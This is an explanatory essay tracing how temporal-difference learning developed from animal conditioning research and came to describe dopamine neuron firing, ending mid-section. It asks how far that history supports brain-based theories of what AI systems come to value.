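# Temporal-difference learning, dopamine, and what their history implies for brain-based theories of AI values

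## Reward, value and the argument from precedent

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict reward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward instead of from examples of correct answers. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD learning in the 1980s. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the same method described the activity of dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond to reward. Since then, they have looked for similar matches between the brain and several newer ideas from AI.

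Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that humans intend, use accounts of how reward shapes human motivation to predict what a powerful AI system will care about. Whether the earlier exchange between reinforcement learning and neuroscience gives a reason to trust such predictions depends on which ideas passed between the two fields and on what a few easily confused words mean.

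### The vocabulary of reward learning

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, use the example of a student who learns by reinforcement that studying for an exam leads to better scores. In reinforcement learning terms, the student is the agent, meaning whatever acts and learns.

| Term | Meaning | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The number or signal that a learner receives as feedback on what has just happened | The satisfaction she feels on seeing a good mark |
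| Reward function | The rule that decides which events produce how much reward | Whatever it is in her that makes a good mark satisfying, and a better one more so |
| Value | The total future reward that a learner can expect from a situation | The satisfaction that lies ahead, on average, once she has sat down with her notes |
| Policy | The rule or network by which an agent chooses actions | Her habits on a free evening |
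| Critic | A learned estimate of value that serves to judge the policy's actions | Her running sense of whether she is on course |
| Reward prediction error | The reward received minus the reward expected | The gap between how the result felt and how she expected it to feel |
| Learning rule | The procedure that turns feedback into changes in the learner | The process by which that gap alters her habits and expectations |

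Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward as something like a signal inside the animal's brain, distinct from the object or event that triggers it. On this view, the mark on an exam paper is not itself the reward. The reward function maps the object or event to the signal. Evolution largely sets this function in animals, and designers set it in AI systems. Reward can also be low when value is high, or the reverse. An evening of revision may be dull throughout and bring almost no reward, but still have a high value because good results tend to follow.

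A prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose, for simplicity, that the student's reward equals her mark, and that she gets 75. The error is plus 15 if she expected 60, minus 15 if she expected 90, and zero if she expected 75, in which case she has nothing to correct. In TD learning, errors can also occur before any reward arrives. If the teacher announces that the exam will cover the one chapter she knows well, her prediction may immediately rise from 60 to 75. The error then occurs at the announcement, and there is no error when she gets the 75.

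The policy and the critic can both learn from this one error. Sutton and Barto explain that the critic's learning rule uses the error to make its estimate more accurate, so that errors shrink towards zero. The policy's learning rule makes the actions that came before a positive error more likely. A student with a good critic can therefore change her habits after an encouraging practice test, weeks before the exam. Without a critic, as in critic-free methods, she has to wait for the mark and then spread the credit or blame over everything she did that term.

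### Value and values

In the table, value is a number assigned to a situation, and it is undefined until someone specifies a reward function. In everyday speech and in AI alignment, the word is usually plural and means what a person or an AI system cares about and pursues. The two senses sound similar enough that readers can mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

Three students might expect the same satisfaction from an evening of chemistry revision, and spend their evenings in the same way, even though one cares about chemistry, another about her father's approval, and the third about marks. If the school cancels the exam, the first may keep reading while the third stops. If someone offers them a stolen copy of the exam paper, they may again respond differently. An observer who knew only the value each student attached to an evening of revision could not have predicted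 these differences.

A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks describe the method as the maximisation of reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which describes reward as a cause of change in the agent. A robot rewarded for picking up litter gets stronger internal routines for recognising litter, seeking it out and putting it away, but it need not desire the reward signal. Turner also made a bolder claim, that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with many-layered neural networks) will not come to care about their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. If this prediction failed for some system, the distinction between reward and values would still hold, because reward would be one of the things that system valued.

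Much of the evidence about dopamine concerns expected reward and how animals learn to predict it. Alignment researchers want to know what an agent will care about, so they need a further step to connect this evidence to their question.

### Dopamine neurons, the striatum and the prefrontal cortex

In mammals, most dopamine neurons lie in small neighbouring clusters in the midbrain. The best known are the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres branch so widely that a single neuron makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells, many of them in the striatum. The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, receives signals from almost the whole cortical surface and helps to select actions. Its output loops back through several relays to the frontal parts of the cortex. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports planning and decision making and also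 receives dopamine. Signals from the cortex and from dopamine neurons meet on the same cells in the striatum, so dopamine is well placed to strengthen or weaken whichever connections were recently active.

Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, report that researchers now link dopamine to reinforcement, the tendency to repeat actions that brought reward, rather than to pleasure, as popular accounts do. The relevant signal is phasic dopamine, the brief bursts and pauses in firing, as distinct from the slow background level. In Sutton and Barto's account, this signal corresponds to the reward prediction error, not to reward itself. They also think the brain is unlikely to contain a single master reward signal like the one an engineer writes into a program. For an animal, "reward" is a convenient summary of many signals from many systems.

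### The argument from precedent

The case for taking brain-based theories of AI values seriously often leans on the earlier exchange. Stated as premises, it runs:

1. Ideas about reward learning have passed successfully between AI and brain science.
2. The newer theories of AI values continue that exchange.
3. So the newer theories deserve confidence.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) give the most forceful argument for the first premise in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. The group, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, reasons that there are a vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence and that very few are likely to work. In their view, the human brain is the only proof that such an intelligence is possible, so clues about how it works narrow the search. They count reinforcement learning among the main contributions of animal research to AI.

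The evidence for the second premise is the theories' own starting points. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, presents Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory as starting from neuroscientifically grounded theories, including reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, works on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence. According to the summary in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, his central claim is that engineers will write an explicit reward function for such a system, and that its alignment will depend heavily on how well they design it.

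*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, makes this argument informally. It starts with the parallel between dopamine responses and reward prediction errors, then describes Byrnes's model of the brain, and finally proposes that neuroscience can help with alignment. A reader who accepts the parallel is then inclined to consider the rest.

That inclination has some basis. The argument is strongest as a claim about starting odds rather than a proof. No one can inspect the values of a system that does not yet exist, so a forecast has to draw on something already known. Engineers have tested whether programs that use ideas about reward learning actually learn, and neuroscientists have tested whether those ideas predict what cells and animals do. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, since a program can play good backgammon whatever neurons are doing. A theory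 of values based on ideas that have passed both tests therefore seems more likely at the outset to be right than one worked out from first principles without either kind of evidence.

How much the precedent supports a new theory depends on what "continue" means in the second premise. A new theory might share the old vocabulary, the old learning rule, or the practice of making predictions that an experiment can refute, and each would support it to a different degree. The Asterisk essay divides the ingredients of modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and places neuroscience's remaining surprises in the training signals. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, makes much the same distinction in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and suspects that AI researchers have neglected the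 highly specific reward and cost functions that evolution may have built. TD learning, the most famous precedent, is a learning rule, but advocates of the brain-based approach are now asking people to look at the reward function, which is a different ingredient.

The Asterisk essay describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details. It also acknowledges that the theory would have little to offer AI safety if large language models turned out to be enough for general intelligence, and that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

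### What "successful transfer" can mean

The first premise covers at least three kinds of success, and each needs its own evidence.

In the most familiar case, inspiration, somebody learns a fact about brains or animal behaviour and builds an algorithm from it. Hassabis and colleagues have this in mind when they call neuroscience a rich source of new algorithms and architectures. Showing inspiration requires evidence that the engineers knew the finding before they designed the algorithm, that a specific feature of the design came from it, and that the program does worse without that feature. A loose resemblance noticed afterwards would not count. Researchers disagree about how often inspiration that meets this standard has occurred. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that ideas flowed mostly from AI to the study of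 the brain.

Explanation runs in that opposite direction when an algorithm that engineers devised for their own purposes turns out to account for what neurons or animals do. Wherever it came from, the algorithm should be judged by whether it predicts recordings and behaviour better than its rivals do, preferably in experiments not yet run when the prediction was made, and by whether interfering with the relevant cells changes learning in the way it implies. Behaviour alone is often too weak a test. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, points out that different learning processes can lead to similar choices, which makes neural evidence the key to choosing between them. But neural evidence can also mislead, because, as Sutton and Barto warn, activity related to reward appears in nearly every part of the brain and the different signals tend to rise and fall together, so a cell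 that seems to carry a prediction error may be carrying something else.

A third claim, validation, is that an explanation of the brain can also support an approach in engineering. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson make this claim explicitly. They report evidence for a recent AI algorithm in the dopamine neurons of mice, and write that this "gives us increased confidence that AI research is on the right track", because the brain, the most intelligent entity they know of, already uses it. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if an algorithm performs poorly in machines but is central to the brain, engineers have reason to devote more resources to it. They add that biological plausibility is a guide and not a requirement, since only what works ultimately matters in engineering.

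Validation needs more support than explanation. Both require that the brain really uses the algorithm, but validation also requires that the brain uses it because it works well, not merely because cells can do nothing better. Engineers who followed hints from the brain should also have fared better than engineers who ignored them. If neuroscientists look in the brain mainly for algorithms that engineers have already made popular, those are the algorithms they will find, and the agreement between the fields is weaker evidence than it appears.

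Even a well-supported case of validation concerns performance, because the "right track" in these discussions means progress towards machines that learn well. The corresponding evidence for a theory of AI values would be a correct prediction of what a system comes to care about after training with a given reward function, especially where pursuing the reward and pursuing the thing that earned it lead to different choices.

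## From animal conditioning to the temporal-difference algorithm

The experiments behind TD learning come from classical conditioning, the procedure Ivan Pavlov made famous with his dogs. Experimenters repeatedly present an animal with a neutral cue, such as a tone, followed by something that matters to it, such as food or a puff of air to the eye. After enough pairings, the animal salivates or blinks at the cue alone. Nothing the animal does affects what comes next, so its response is a fairly direct sign of what it predicts.

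### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Pairing a cue with food does not always make an animal respond to the cue. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained animals with one cue until they responded reliably, then presented a second cue together with the first and kept the outcome the same. When he tested the second cue alone, the animals responded weakly, although the same number of pairings produces a strong response to a cue that is trained by itself. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that the first cue already predicted the outcome, so the animals had nothing new to learn from the second.

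Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into a formula in 1972. Every cue has an associative strength, which starts at zero. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes as follows:

change in strength = η × (λ − total strength of all cues present)

Here λ (lambda) is the size of the outcome, and η (eta) is a learning rate that sets how much of the error to correct on each trial. Suppose food counts as 1 and a light has already reached a strength of 1. When a tone joins the light, their total strength is 1 + 0, so the error is 0 and the tone's strength stays at 0, which is the blocking effect.

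Niv notes that the formula also correctly predicted effects psychologists had not known about. If a light and a tone each reach a strength of 1 in separate training, the animal should expect 2 when they appear together. The usual single portion of food then gives an error of −1, so both strengths should fall, even though food followed on every trial. Animals do respond less after this treatment.

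The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published nearly the same formula in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987), Sutton and Barto recall pointing out the match in 1981. They do not find it surprising, because the psychologists' models and the engineers' methods had to meet similar demands.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule fails in two important cases. One is second-order conditioning. Suppose an animal has learned that a light brings food, and then hears a tone followed by the light, without food. It begins to respond to the tone, although food has never followed it. Niv's everyday example is money, which people learn to want because of what it leads to. But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, if the tone and the light count as one trial, their total strength is 1 and the outcome is 0, so the error is −1 and the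 tone should end up with a negative strength.

The other case is timing. The rule updates strengths once per trial, so it does not account for the order or spacing of events within the trial. Animals are sensitive to both. For example, they generally respond more when the food follows the cue sooner.

### Klopf's neurons and the 1981 rule

The work that filled these gaps began in 1972, when Harry Klopf, a physiologist employed by the US Air Force, speculated that each neuron is a hedonist, adjusting its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. In the late 1970s, Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to judge whether this idea was new and worth pursuing. Sutton later joined as a graduate student. Barto and Sutton (1981) reported the project's assessment in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*.

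Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, recalls that his group was first surprised by how little real trial-and-error learning it found in earlier AI research. Many researchers had meant to study it but built systems that learned by being given correct answers. The group concluded that Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing.

Psychologists had long known that a cue that reliably precedes food can itself come to work as a reward. Sutton and Barto built this into a learning rule in a model of conditioning that they published in 1981. The model is a single neuron-like unit. It has one input for each cue, with an adjustable weight, and one for the food, with a fixed weight. Its output is the weighted sum of whatever is present. The weight of each cue changes from moment to moment:

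change in weight = c × (output now − output a moment ago) × trace of the cue

The constant c is a learning rate. The trace is a fading record of the cue's recent activity, so a cue that has just ended can still gain or lose weight. Learning therefore occurs when the output changes. When a light that already predicts food comes on, the output jumps, and a tone that came just before the light gains weight. The model thus produced some second-order conditioning, as well as blocking and timing effects.

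The model's weakness was how it handled food. Food entered the output like any other cue, so its arrival raised the output and strengthened the cue, its departure lowered the output and weakened the cue, and its continued presence had no effect. Sutton and Barto's original simulations used a very long outcome, so every trace had faded before the outcome ended. John Moore and colleagues found in 1986 that the model went wrong with shorter outcomes. In a standard procedure where the cue and the outcome end together, the cue never gained a positive association, whatever the interval between their onsets, although animals learn well in this procedure.

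### The actor-critic and the TD error

By then Sutton and Barto had a better rule, which they had developed for a control problem. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson, another of Barto's students, published a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. Dozens of pushes might precede a failure, and the signal didn't show which of them had caused it.

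Their solution, now called the actor-critic architecture, had two parts. The actor chose which way to push the cart, and the critic learned to predict failure. When the pole began to lean dangerously, the critic predicted a higher chance of failure, and this change immediately penalized the preceding push.

The critic's learning rule, which Sutton studied at length in his 1984 dissertation, contains what is now the standard TD error, written δ (delta):

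δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value of the current situation, V(next) is the value of the one that follows, and r is any reward received in between. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The update then moves the current value part of the way towards the new evidence:

new V(now) = old V(now) + ηδ

The formula follows from the definition of value. If V(now) is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, then everything after the first term is γ times the same kind of sum, starting one step later. A correct V(now) must therefore equal, on average, the next reward plus γV(next). The TD error measures how far the learner's current estimates are from satisfying this equation.

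Discounting keeps the sum finite when rewards might go on forever. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* also interprets it as a risk of death, so that an animal with a γ of 0.95 behaves as if it had a 5% chance of dying at every step. When γ is 0, the animal cares only about the immediate reward, and TD learning becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

### A worked example

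Suppose an animal encounters a cue, then a delay, then a reward of 1, and then the trial ends. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at 0. The value of the time before the cue is fixed at 0 because the cue arrives without warning.

In trial 1, the animal moves from the cue to the delay. No reward arrives and both values are 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Then the reward arrives and the trial ends, which gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of the delay rises by half of this, to 0.5.

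In trial 2, entering the delay produces an error before the reward arrives, because the delay is now worth 0.5 and the cue is still worth 0. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the value of the cue rises to 0.25. At the reward, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of the delay rises to 0.75. In trial 3, the errors are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on entering the delay and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 at the reward.

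| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error on entering the delay | Error at the time of reward | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After long training, reward omitted | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

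On every rewarded trial the errors add up to 1. Training moves the error earlier in the trial without changing this total. After long training, the whole error of 1 occurs when the cue appears, because nothing predicted the cue, and the reward produces no error. If the experimenter withholds the reward, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the reward should have come. This pattern later made the comparison with dopamine neurons possible.

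The example also shows how second-order conditioning arises. In trial 2, the cue gains value only because the delay has become valuable. A tone gains value in the same way when it is followed by a light already paired with food. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* adds that the tone's value should not last if food never follows the pair, since the animal can eventually learn that the tone signals a light without food. In experiments with many such pairings, animals do stop treating the tone as a sign of food and start treating it as a sign that no food is coming.

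### Why learning from one's own next prediction works

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated TD learning from the control systems that had contained it and gave the first proofs that it works, though correcting one guess with another may look circular. His example is a weather forecaster who predicts each day from Monday whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a conventional learner keeps Monday's forecast in memory until Saturday and then compares it with the weather. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it makes Tuesday's forecast.

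Suppose the forecasts from Monday to Friday give a 50, 75, 60, 80 and 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and it rains. Counting Saturday's rain as 100%, the daily changes are +25, −15, +20, +10 and +10. They add up to 50, which is the error in Monday's forecast. A learner that applies each change in full to all the earlier days therefore makes the same total correction as one that waits for Saturday's outcome. Sutton proved this equivalence for forecasts that are weighted sums of the inputs. The learner can also compute its corrections as it goes, so it stores less and avoids a burst of computing at the end. The simplest version of TD learning, the one in the worked example, passes each change back only one step. Sutton also defined methods between passing changes back one step and passing them back in full to every earlier day. In these methods, the correction gets smaller the further back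 it goes.

Passing the change back only one step has an advantage when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a familiar light has led to food 10 times out of 100. Then a new tone comes before the light, and food happens to follow. A learner that uses only the final outcome moves the tone's value towards 1, while a TD learner moves it towards 0.1, the value of the light, which summarises the hundred earlier trials. If the tone makes no difference to how often food follows the light, 0.1 is a much better estimate. If food follows the light more often after the tone, the TD learner has to treat "light after tone" as a separate situation, or its estimate will be too low. TD learning therefore depends on a description of the present that includes everything relevant to the future.

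Real rewards keep the process from being circular. In the worked example, the value of the delay moves towards an actual reward, and the value of the cue then moves towards the value of the delay. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which Sutton identifies as the earliest known use of a TD method, had no such link to real outcomes. It adjusted its score for each board position towards its score for a later one, but it never adjusted the score of a final position to match a win or a loss. A program like this could make its scores perfectly consistent by giving every position the same score, but those scores would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel found that his program sometimes got worse with practice, and Sutton suspects this happened because its scores weren't tied to wins and losses. Samuel could get the program improving again by resetting its largest weight to zero.

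With the anchor in place, Sutton proved that the one-step method's predictions converge on the correct ones in certain simple cases. He also proved that, when the learner repeatedly goes through a limited set of experiences, the method makes the best predictions those experiences allow. It has an advantage over conventional learning only when evidence arrives in stages, because the two approaches are the same when a single event settles whether a prediction was right.

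TD learning is also connected to dynamic programming, a method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for planning a sequence of decisions. Dynamic programming usually works backwards from the end of the sequence, which a learner cannot do because it experiences events in order. Barto explains that TD learning gets the same effect from many forward passes, as when value spread from the reward to the delay in trial 1 and from the delay to the cue in trial 2. He says this connection surprised him most at the time.

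### The return to conditioning, and the question of dates

Sutton and Barto applied the critic's rule to animal learning again in their 1987 paper, calling their new model of conditioning a minor variant of the rule. The model gave food its own term, r, so that food counted for as long as it was present, as it seems to in experiments. It also included γ, which they set at 0.95 in their simulations. These changes dealt with the problems that Moore and colleagues had found, and Sutton and Barto judged that the model handled the effects of timing within a trial better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They set out the theory again in a 1990 chapter, the version Niv cites.

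The model still left some animal behavior unexplained, and some of these gaps were inherited from Rescorla and Wagner's model. For instance, if an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it is later slower to learn that the tone predicts food. In TD learning, those early trials produce no error, so they should have no effect.

The 1981 model learned from the difference between successive predictions, so it was a TD method in the broad sense. Sutton's 1988 paper lists it among earlier TD methods, which gives some basis to accounts that date TD learning to 1981. But the 1981 rule had no separate term for reward and no discounting, and it did not estimate the total reward to come. It would not produce the errors in the table above, because the end of the reward would generate an error of its own. The formula with r and γ belongs to the critic of 1983 and 1984, but the idea is older.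 Sutton credits Ian Witten with proposing, in 1977, to update predictions of discounted future reward from an error of this kind. The general theory dates from 1988.

### How much biology contributed

Gershman accepts that studies of animal learning inspired TD learning, but he thinks the inspiration was weak. The 1981 paper and the 1990 chapter drew on largely the same experiments, yet only the chapter used the TD algorithm. If the animal data had strongly inspired the algorithm, he reasons, Sutton and Barto should have found it in 1981, when they first tried to explain those data. Between the two publications, they worked out what problem a reward learner has to solve. In his view, they could model the animal correctly only after they had solved the engineering problem.

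The 1987 paper supports much of this. It describes the improved model of conditioning as coming from the critic, which Sutton and Barto had built to assign credit over time. The failures that Moore and colleagues reported in 1986 cannot have suggested the separate reward term, because the critic already had it in 1983. Those failures gave Sutton and Barto a reason to revise their model of animal conditioning, but the revision came from their earlier engineering work.

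The same paper also describes the critic as closely related to the 1981 model of conditioning, which it says was strongly influenced by Klopf. Barto recalls that the Amherst group studied psychologists' theories of learning from the start, and Niv adds that Sutton studied psychology before turning to computing. The engineers of 1983 were therefore working from a model of animal learning that already contained the central mechanism, in which a change in prediction acts as a reward. Gershman's comparison shows that the animal data were not sufficient to produce the whole algorithm, but they may still have contributed substantially to this mechanism.

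They may not have been necessary either. Sutton and Barto came through psychology, but that was probably not the only route. Samuel arrived at a similar mechanism through checkers, and Barto says that his group did not fully appreciate the connection at first. Witten also reached his version independently of the Amherst work.

Findings about the brain contributed very little to TD learning. Klopf's hedonistic neurons were a conjecture. Barto writes that even later discoveries about dopamine do not directly support it, although a 2018 experiment on mice made it more plausible. The conjecture was useful because it led two researchers to the literature on animal learning, where they found a mechanism worth building. So TD learning is a reasonable precedent for taking ideas from experiments on behaviour, but a poor one for designing algorithms from knowledge of brain circuits, which its inventors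 did not use.

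## The temporal-difference error found in dopamine neurons

While Sutton and Barto were developing TD learning, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz was recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. The neurons' firing followed reward, although there was reason to expect it to follow movement, since the loss of these neurons causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease.

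### Recordings from awake monkeys

*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) summarises the experiments that Schultz's group had published by 1993. In one, a monkey reached into a box it could not see into and found either a piece of apple on the end of a wire or only the wire. More than 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the monkey touched the apple, but not when it moved its arm or touched the bare wire. When the opening of the box's door was the signal to reach, 77% of the neurons fired at the door opening and no longer responded to the apple.

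In another task, a light signalled the monkey to move its hand from a resting key to a lever, and a drop of juice came half a second after the lever press. Early in training, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

When a monkey that was still learning pressed the wrong lever, it got no juice, and a dopamine neuron's firing fell below its background rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the neuron's input must have carried information about when the juice was due.

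Schultz's group also varied the timing of the signals. In one version of the task, an instruction light came on exactly one second before a trigger light that told the monkey to move, and the trained monkeys' neurons did not respond to the trigger light. The neurons did respond to it when the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds.

### Matching the recordings to the formula

In his *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, Montague (2018) recalls joining Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in 1990. There he met Peter Dayan, who had been working on the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The two theorists came to dopamine through their assignment, which was to find out what information the brainstem's widely branching neurons send to the rest of the brain.

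The standard idea about learning in the brain, due to the psychologist Donald Hebb, was that a connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. But a 1984 experiment on sea snails had found that joint activity was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a further input was also needed. In 1993 Montague, Dayan and their colleagues proposed a learning rule in which this further input was a prediction error. The anatomy of dopamine neurons suited the proposal because a neuron that sends the same impulses down all its branches can broadcast only one number at a time, which is all TD learning needs.

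James Houk, James Adams and Barto published a similar interpretation in 1995, in a book that also contained a chapter by Schultz's group. They suggested that one set of neurons in the striatum served as the critic and another as the actor.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) combined the recordings with the theory in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the article that made the idea famous. They proposed that a dopamine neuron's firing rate equals its background rate plus the TD error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). The table applies this formula to the recordings, with the juice counted as 1 and no discounting (γ = 1).

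| What happens | Recorded firing | r | V(next) | V(now) | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Burst | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A light that predicts juice comes on | Burst | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The predicted juice arrives | No change | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The predicted juice does not arrive | Dip | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The burst at unexpected juice comes from the reward term, r. The burst at the light comes from V(next), because the light raises the monkey's expected reward before any juice arrives. When the predicted juice arrives, r and V(now) cancel out. When it doesn't, only V(now) remains, and subtracting it produces the dip. The worked example in the previous section produced the same errors after long training.

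The responses to the trigger light also fit the temporal-difference error if later rewards count for less (γ below 1). The monkey learns nothing new from a trigger that always comes after one second. But when the trigger comes at a random time, the monkey learns that the juice is now close, so the value rises and the error is positive.

Schultz and colleagues report that each type of response occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons, so not every cell matched the temporal-difference error. The neurons also responded to unfamiliar objects for the first few presentations, whether or not reward followed.

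### What the theory predicted in advance

The theory mostly matched findings that were already known. Schultz's group had published the shift in response from juice to cue and the dip by 1993, and the 1997 article reviewed that work rather than reporting a new experiment. Explaining old data is usually weaker evidence than predicting new data, since a theorist can adjust a theory until it fits. But the formula itself left little room for adjustment here, because Sutton and Barto had settled it years earlier for other purposes.

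The theorists had more freedom in describing how the brain keeps time. They assumed that each cue starts a series of internal signals, one for each moment after the cue begins, each with its own adjustable weight. This lets the model use a light to predict juice exactly one second later. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over such periods.

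Under this assumption, if the juice comes half a second early, the neurons should fire a burst at the surprise and then dip at the usual time, because the later signals in the row still predict juice. Schultz's group found the burst in 1996, but no dip. The 1997 article counts these timing experiments in the model's favour, although the row of signals it describes would produce the dip.

The article also made two predictions for future experiments. The first, that the burst will move to the earliest reliable cue when several precede a reward, was close to what the fixed one-second delay had already shown. The second was new. If a monkey learns that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should cause a dip when it would normally appear. A later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013), concluded that dopamine responses are a good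 reflection of these higher-order errors, in which one cue predicts another.

Tests of the link between dopamine and learning began a few years before 2005, but Montague says Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher published the first proper quantitative ones that year.

### Blocking in monkeys and unblocking in rats

A dopamine neuron might come to respond to any cue that appears often enough with juice. If so, its response would show which things had occurred together, but would be weak evidence of prediction errors. Kamin's blocking procedure can test whether pairing alone is enough, because the blocked cue appears with the reward as often as any other cue but never with a prediction error.

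In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used this procedure with monkeys. The monkeys first learned that picture A brought juice and picture B did not. The experimenters then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. The juice was surprising only after B and Y. When X and Y later each appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X.

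The neurons followed the same pattern. Of the 85 that Waelti and colleagues tested, 39 responded only to Y, 16 to both Y and X, 30 to neither, and none only to X. Many of the 16 had also responded to picture B before it had ever brought juice, which suggests they were responding to a general resemblance between the pictures. Firing dipped in 30 of the 85 neurons when no juice followed Y, but in only one when no juice followed X.

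This is strong evidence that prediction errors govern what dopamine neurons learn to respond to. It doesn't favour TD learning in particular, since the older Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts blocking. And recordings alone couldn't show that the bursts cause learning.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether dopamine bursts cause learning by artificially producing the missing burst. Their rats learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port, then heard the sound while seeing a visual cue. Normally, because the sound already predicted the sugar water, it would block learning about the visual cue. The researchers made some rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to laser light so they could activate them for one second just as the sugar water arrived. One control group received the same laser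 light but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to it. Another had responsive neurons but was stimulated between trials.

On the first test trial with the visual cue alone, the rats with well-timed bursts spent more time at the port than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. To check whether the stimulation simply made the sugar water more attractive, Steinberg and colleagues paired it with one of two equally liked flavours. The rats' preference did not change.

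They then replaced the sugar water with plain water, which normally makes rats lose interest in the cue. Rats that received bursts along with the water kept responding. A day later, with no stimulation, they still went to the port faster than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), later experimenters also showed that briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error.

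### Whether the response moves backwards through time

In the worked example, the error appeared in the delay between cue and reward before it reached the cue. If dopamine neurons carry this error, their burst should move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no such intermediate stage.

For years, experimenters mainly saw the dopamine response to a reward shrink and the response to the cue that predicted it grow. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, found that the response to an expected reward fell within a single session, but the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to develop. They considered this hard to reconcile with simple TD models. The mice had also learned to lick in anticipation long before the odour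 response had fully developed.

In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported the gradual backward shift in mice, in both the activity of dopamine neurons and dopamine release in the ventral striatum. The shift is the most specific behaviour that TD learning had predicted, and no one had designed the theory to fit it. Failing to find it would have been weaker evidence against TD learning as a whole, because versions that pass each correction back over several steps at once produce a much less visible shift.

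### What the bursts teach

In TD learning, the error changes the value of a cue. A cue can also become associated with a particular outcome without gaining value of its own, as when a smell brings a certain food to mind. Steinberg's rats might have gone to the port because the visual cue had become valuable or because it made them expect sugar water, and their behaviour would have looked the same either way.

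Three later rat experiments addressed this ambiguity. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), the experimenters switched on dopamine neurons while rats learned sequences of events, with and without reward. The earlier cues became associated with whatever followed them, even another neutral cue, but did not acquire value.

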